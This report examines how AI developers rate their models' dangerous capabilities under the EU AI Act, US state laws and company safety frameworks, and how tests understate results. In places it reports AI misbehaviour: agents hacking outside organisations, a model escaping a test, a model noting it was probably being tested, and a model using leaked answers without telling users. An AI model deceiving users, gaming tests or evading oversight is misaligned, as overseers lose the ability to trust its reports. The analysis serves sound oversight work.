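In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The hazard rating is less clearly a case of deceit, because FAA guidance itself assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and an outside engineer might have used the same figure. The inquiries examined this rating because two aircraft had crashed, so they don't show how many of the industry's other hazard ratings were accurate or too cautious.

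### How much of this applies to AI

In the bank, factory and air-quality cases, the figures were skewed in favour of whoever reported them, usually by more when more depended on the result. Hiring outsiders did not help in Gujarat while the factories could choose and pay them. These findings make it more plausible that AI developers' self-assessments are too low. Banks with plenty of capital were often cautious, which suggests that the developers a delay would hurt most need the closest scrutiny.

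Researchers could establish this only because they could check many of the companies' estimates against a second figure. If a bank estimates a 1% chance of default on each of 1,000 similar loans, it expects ten defaults, and twenty would be hard to explain as bad luck. There is no such record for AI developers, because each releases only a few major models a year and a wrong rating may never be discovered.

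There is also no agreed way to measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to misreporting. Two teams that test an AI model may elicit its capabilities differently and honestly reach different results.

Only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks, too few for the kind of statistical analysis that showed German banks were understating risk. But with so few companies, an AI regulator with enough staff could examine every important rating closely, whereas German supervisors had to check hundreds of models at once.

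## Which AI obligations rest on the developer's own assessment, and who checks it?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply to developers that exceed a set amount of computing power or revenue, both of which an outsider with access to the company's records could check. None of these laws sets the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these capability thresholds are in developers' own safety frameworks. The developer writes them, judges whether its model has reached them, and can revise them.

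| Rule | Trigger | Who measures it | What crossing costs | Who checks | What a false figure risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developer | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
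| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Developer | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Developer | Much the same | Attorney general and, from 2028, a yearly auditor | Civil penalties |
| Safety frameworks | A described level of capability | Developer | Safeguards, delay or narrower access | Usually nobody with power over the developer | Embarrassment, and a penalty where a law forbids misleading statements |

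### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations qualifies. Developers can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

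The developer makes this calculation itself, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The duties apply if the Commission finds the argument too weak. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas a low capability rating usually stands unless someone refutes it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

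The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail, and most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission. Under the Code, each developer sets its own capability thresholds, called risk tiers, and decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can already do.

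The Code also requires the developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model. The developer can skip this if the model is similar enough to one it has already found acceptably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It must explain in a report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators, or why it chose the ones it did. This is close to a comply-or-explain duty, except that the explanation goes to the regulator, not the public.

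### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions.

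Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. It also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

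In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. In November the Commission was still collecting information and asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

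The investigation shows how much the regulator depends on what developers disclose. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

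The AI Office needs staff to verify developers' assessments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The report found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough staff, the Office would have to start from developers' own assessments, as a small fiscal council has to start from the ministry's figures.

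### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

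The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not define how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. The developer's framework must describe its own thresholds for this and how it assesses them. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the extent to which outsiders took part, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

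In California, a developer's own framework therefore determines what the developer must do when a model crosses a capability threshold. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn far more.

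SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes but also makes wishful judgement hard to punish. If a team stops testing early and sincerely concludes that its model is below the threshold, the attorney general would have to show that this conclusion was unreasonable. The law is better at deterring a developer from publishing a lower rating than the one in its files.

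New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and much of it is modelled on the other two laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only the attorneys general can bring cases under the Illinois and New York laws, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so a member of the public who suspects a false rating cannot sue under them.

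Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

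The audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Checking these is different from retesting the model. If a developer's framework requires an evaluation by a qualified team before each release, an auditor can confirm that the team did the evaluation and that the right executive signed the result, without knowing whether the team missed half of the model's capabilities. The developer also selects and pays the auditor. This arrangement produced unreliable pollution readings from factories in Gujarat, although those factories did not face rules like Illinois's on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

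### What three safety frameworks say

The table compares the biological and chemical weapons thresholds of three leading developers. Anthropic's column comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The others come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
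|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
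| What follows | Continued use of its existing safeguards against misuse and theft | Sufficient safeguards before release | A reviewed argument before release that safeguards make the risk acceptable |

The three thresholds depend on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". If novices in a trial complete 30% of the steps towards a weapon without a model and 40% with it, two careful teams could look at those same figures and disagree about whether the help is significant.

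Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more numerical, but it still needs judgement. The company would consider it crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing each year and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would mean two years' gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would have to estimate both the actual rate and how much of it was due to AI rather than to additional staff and chips.

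A model can also cross one company's threshold in an area where another company has none. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a field under active assessment until February 2026, when it removed the reference without explanation, according to GovAI.

Each of the three companies makes the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees management's decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders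 to override the internal safety group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

### Changing the threshold instead of the rating

If a model's ability is 72 and the threshold is 70, the developer can rate the model accurately and still avoid the duties. It can raise the threshold to 80, or keep the threshold and remove the duties. These changes are easier to see than a low rating. Illinois and California both require a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but neither state has to approve the change.

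Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, with a changelog that gives reasons for many of the changes. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models that reached the current one. In May 2025, the month it began applying its "ASL-3" security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skills to steal a model, from the threats the standard had to withstand. Anthropic said that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

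The February 2026 revision was much larger. It dropped Anthropic's implied commitment to pause development or release if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. It also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group. For example, protecting a model against theft by hostile states became a recommendation.

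Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies did not settle whether the models were dangerous. Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

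Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason that bears on self-assessment. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

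This is testimony from inside a developer that the burden of crossing a threshold put pressure on the assessment. It is limited as evidence because Karnofsky had argued for the revision for about a year, partly on the basis of that pressure, and because his view that the ratings remained reasonable is also a self-assessment. Even so, employees seldom volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under pressure, and his account fits what the shading model predicts when the duties are very burdensome.

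The same model partly supports Karnofsky's remedy. He expects staff to find it easier to write honest risk reports when a bad finding no longer triggers a drastic penalty. In the model, a developer has no reason to understate its findings if crossing the threshold imposes no burden on it. But such a threshold can protect people only by informing those who might act on the finding, such as the company's board, its customers or a government.

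GovAI's analysts worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also objected that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They became more favourable after a closer look, partly because the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better to admit this limit than to retain a commitment the company would not follow.

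Others were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* attributed the change to growing profit incentives, and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release AI that they judged highly dangerous. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the new policy requires it to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months.

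On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later Anthropic's new policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing invites suspicion, although Anthropic had been planning the revision for much longer than two weeks. It also hadn't escaped the work entirely, because it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models. But a company that finds a threshold too vague to apply can make it clearer, add a safety margin or remove it, and Anthropic chose the option that reduced its obligations.

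Anthropic then revised the remaining threshold twice. In April it specified that the speed of AI progress had to double, not just the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing. For example, if AI tools keep progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, they have doubled the rate of progress, but the model is still below the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend would not show. Both changes are defensible on those grounds, and both ruled out readings under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner.

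Other developers have also made their commitments more conditional. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

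### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

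The results by subject help to show which weaknesses developers could fix now:

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

A company could improve its governance a great deal by copying its competitors, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific advances. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best practices scored poorly on risk analysis. Every company scored under 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard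 to tell later whether they did what they said.

The percentages depend on which items SaferAI counted and how it weighted them. They measure written commitments, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 revision.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter control of AI, assesses companies' practices as well as their promises. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies. On safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Because the scales differ, these grades can't be compared with SaferAI's, which look harsher. Both assessments ranked Anthropic's framework highest among those they graded and found that even the leading frameworks lack measurable thresholds and clear independent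 oversight.

### The outside assessors

Five bodies do much of the outside assessment of advanced models, or have the power to do it:

| Body | Who runs and funds it | How it gets access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Voluntary agreements | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements | No |
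| METR | Non-profit organisation funded by donations | Invitation from the developer | No |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation funded by grants and contracts | Invitation from the developer | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Legal power to demand it | Yes, through the Commission |

The British and American institutes can get deep access when a developer wants their help. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the British institute had tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, using versions of its models without some of the usual protections, and had sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. CAISI, the American institute, found two flaws in an OpenAI product called ChatGPT Agent. An intruder who combined them with another attack could, about half the time, take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working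 day.

In both cases the institutes were looking for weaknesses in safeguards. A developer benefits from learning about these early, so its interests mostly match the tester's. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold is less welcome, because it may delay the release. The public usually learns what the institutes found from a summary the developer publishes.

METR tests how well models can work on their own for long periods. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but they give it free access to models, and it depends on them for time and permission. It had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025. In its GPT-5 report that August, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text, so readers can't tell whether this changed what METR wrote.

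Anthropic gave METR more freedom in October 2025, when METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage its work. METR saw a less redacted version than the public did, agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, and published its disagreements with some of the arguments. METR mainly judged Anthropic's evidence, like a fiscal council that assesses a ministry's forecast without making its own.

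Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive their users or developers. In May 2025 it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version in which it said the problem was largely fixed. In January 2026 Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. The model's outputs often included statements that it was probably being tested, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much more time to learn anything useful. Anthropic reported this and released the model on schedule, as the release did not depend on Apollo's approval.

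Anthropic's current policy sets better terms for formal reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the report and the company, but may not publish trade secrets or other confidential information.

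Anthropic is automatically required to commission such a review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. If Anthropic rates a model below the threshold, no automatic review follows that might correct the rating, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures.

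Governments can overrule a developer even without an AI law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of the model's release, and later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. The department used its powers over exports. CAISI, which is part of the same department, has no such authority under its agreements with developers.

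The EU AI Office is the only one of the five that has both a right to access models and the power to act on what it finds. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then require safeguards or take the model off the EU market. Unlike the voluntary assessors, the AI Office does not risk losing access to the next model if its findings displease the developer.

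## How can a capability test come out too low?

Even an assessor with a legal right to test a model can get a result that is too low. A tester makes a long series of choices and can lower the score at most of them without making a false statement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, describes many of these choices, so we can follow the tests of its biological weapons capabilities from the choice of tasks to the verdict.

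### Tasks that stand in for the danger

A company cannot let a novice try to build a biological weapon to find out whether its model would help, so it has to choose safer tasks that need similar abilities. Anthropic tested for its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, with long planning tasks in virology, virology questions that include images, and a task about getting DNA designs past suppliers' screening. It tested for its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, with two tasks on predicting how unfamiliar biological sequences behave. Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was.

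A capability test gives too low a result if it leaves out something the model does well. Anthropic warns that its automated tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. Grading can also lower the result. In the DNA task, the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work, but it may also accept designs that would fail, so the score could be too low or too high. Anthropic plans to drop the task.

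### Versions that refuse

Companies train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals lower a model's test scores, but an attacker who got around them or stole the model could still use its dangerous capabilities. For several tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without these safeguards. This version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it was somewhat weaker at scientific reasoning than the released model. The company stands by its conclusions but says these problems modestly reduce its confidence in them.

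OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes another method, which is to detect refusals and count them as successes. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if testers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. If the threshold were 60%, the model would fall below it only when refusals count as failures.

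### Tools, attempts and computing power

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early case of weak elicitation. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. After a project called Naptime gave it better tools, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

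More computing can raise scores even if the tools stay the same. Testers measure a model's budget in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes as it works. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. It then estimated the length of task the models could complete four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best recent models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results in simulated multi-step attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

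Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A developer that keeps the same budget from one model to the next will therefore tend to underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than the last one's.

Cost is a weak excuse for a small token budget in this kind of test. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. More tasks, more repeats and larger token budgets would raise the total, but it would have to be much higher to be a significant expense for a company that trains advanced models.

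Cyber tasks may respond unusually well to extra computing, because a model can check whether its attack has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models in other fields. They raised the budgets far above the usual level and let the models submit further answers. They also calculated what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the same budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the average gains in percentage points:

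| Tasks | Budget above the usual level | Further answers after the first | Ten attempts sharing one budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Expert questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

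The columns overlap, so we cannot add them up. The mathematics figures rest on only 12 tasks. Larger budgets produced small gains in software partly because the starting budgets were already large, with testers giving models up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%.

The scores for further answers also count only the model's best answer, which a user might not recognise. On the medical tasks, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not.

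A test can understate a model's capability if it reports only the chance of success on a single attempt, because an attacker may be able to try several times. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. A developer could truthfully report either 20% or 67%. The higher figure fits an attacker who can see at once which attempt worked, as with a break-in to a computer, but fits less well if checking an attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

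For one of its biological sequence tasks, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 one million tokens and two hours of work with its tools. This limit allows a fair comparison with the human participants, who had two to three hours, but an attacker would not face it. In another version of the task, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts by an older model. Its scores rose on every measure, although we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra time rather than the reports.

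### How long the testers have

Elicitation also takes human time. In one exercise, Anthropic gave teams of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The company says getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers experienced with such models. A determined group with months to work would probably get more out of the model than these teams did.

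A developer can reduce this problem by tying its testing effort to what attackers could manage. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's framework, under which testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers they have in mind. They rated the framework fairly well on this point but wanted the company to state what resources it assumed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only seven of twelve company policies address elicitation.

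### What score counts as crossing

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% of 50 cyber tasks, and its model solves 21, or 42%. The model might have done better or worse on another 50 tasks of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 28% to 56%.

If the developer requires only the score to be under 50%, it will rate the model below the threshold. If it requires the upper end of the interval to be under 50%, it cannot give that rating, because the model solved more than the 18 tasks this rule allows.

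Now suppose another team uses better tools and more attempts, and the same model solves 30 tasks, or 60%. The elicitation gap is 18 percentage points.

| What must be under 50% for a rating below the threshold | 21 tasks solved (interval 28% to 56%) | 30 tasks solved (interval 46% to 74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | Below | Below |
| The score itself | Below | Not below |
| Upper end of the interval | Not below | Not below |

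The 60% result lies outside the first team's confidence interval. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for weak elicitation, which adding tasks would not fix. If the first team had used 500 tasks and the model had again solved 42%, the interval would have run from 38% to 46%, giving a more precise estimate of how the model performs with poor tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats proper elicitation and statistical uncertainty as separate issues that testers should address.

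If the upper end must be under 50%, a model whose true rate is 42% would still miss this standard about three times in four on a test of 50 tasks. The developer could solve this by running more tasks, so the stricter rule gives it a reason to test more, while a rule based on the lower end would reward it for testing less.

### Who reads an unclear result

Anthropic published numerical benchmarks for most of its biological tests. It had decided that a score above 0.80 on the two virology planning tasks would be notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It also passed at least one benchmark on each of the two tasks related to new weapons, and on one of those tasks it outscored at least three quarters of the human participants.

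Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model was below its higher threshold, mainly because experts who had worked with the model found that it rarely had original ideas, presented overoptimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research. These reasons are sensible, and Anthropic describes the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a verdict. But the verdict therefore depended on how the company interpreted expert opinions, and the experts did not always agree. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero.

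On a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets would have been just as much of a problem had the score been low, and a developer has less reason to look for faults in a low score.

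Developers sometimes choose caution when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had trouble telling whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower biological threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. This added little burden because Anthropic was already applying the necessary safeguards to earlier models. OpenAI also acted on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, even though the consequences were burdensome.

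Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so it matters what a developer does when in doubt. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that several safety frameworks treat measured performance as actual ability. A company that promises safeguards for every model that reaches a threshold can keep that promise only for the models it recognises as having reached it.

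### Choices that raise the result

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The most familiar cause is test questions and answers leaking into the training data. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. Anthropic used unpublished data in its sequence tasks to prevent this.

Answers can also leak into the test. To check its models' honesty, Anthropic gave them coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files. In 70% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. Testers who judged the model only by its results and final message could mistake this for skill.

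The tasks may also be easier than causing real harm. Simulated people may be easier to influence than real ones, and a model that can do one step of an attack may fail at the next. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it substantially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. Experts who take part in a test can also raise the result by supplying knowledge that a novice would lack. In Anthropic's exercises, participants needed their own expertise to tell the model's promising ideas from speculation.

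Some corrections for underestimation can make a score too high. Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate, because the model might have answered wrongly if it had not refused. Telling a model which of its answers are correct gives it help that many attackers could not provide. A low score under such generous rules is good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is above.

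### What company reports left out

Outsiders can weigh these choices only if developers report them. Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results implied safety. For example, OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its High threshold but had not crossed it, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests but did not compare the scores with human performance.

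Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks in Anthropic's own tests, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. The next version, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites a similar finding by METR. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

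Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts at each AI research task and to count one success as a pass. It reasoned that a model that succeeds one time in ten could probably be improved to succeed much more often. At the time of the review, Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed only one attempt at such tasks.

The review does not show how common these problems were. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. A poorly supported conclusion may still be true. Stein-Perlman accepts, for example, that the model in Meta's 5% result lacked dangerous cyber abilities.

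The companies have since changed some of what they claim and report. In an August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, but argued that safeguards made the models safe. For those models, a safeguard that fails matters more than a test score that is too low, but the scores still matter for higher thresholds and other dangers.

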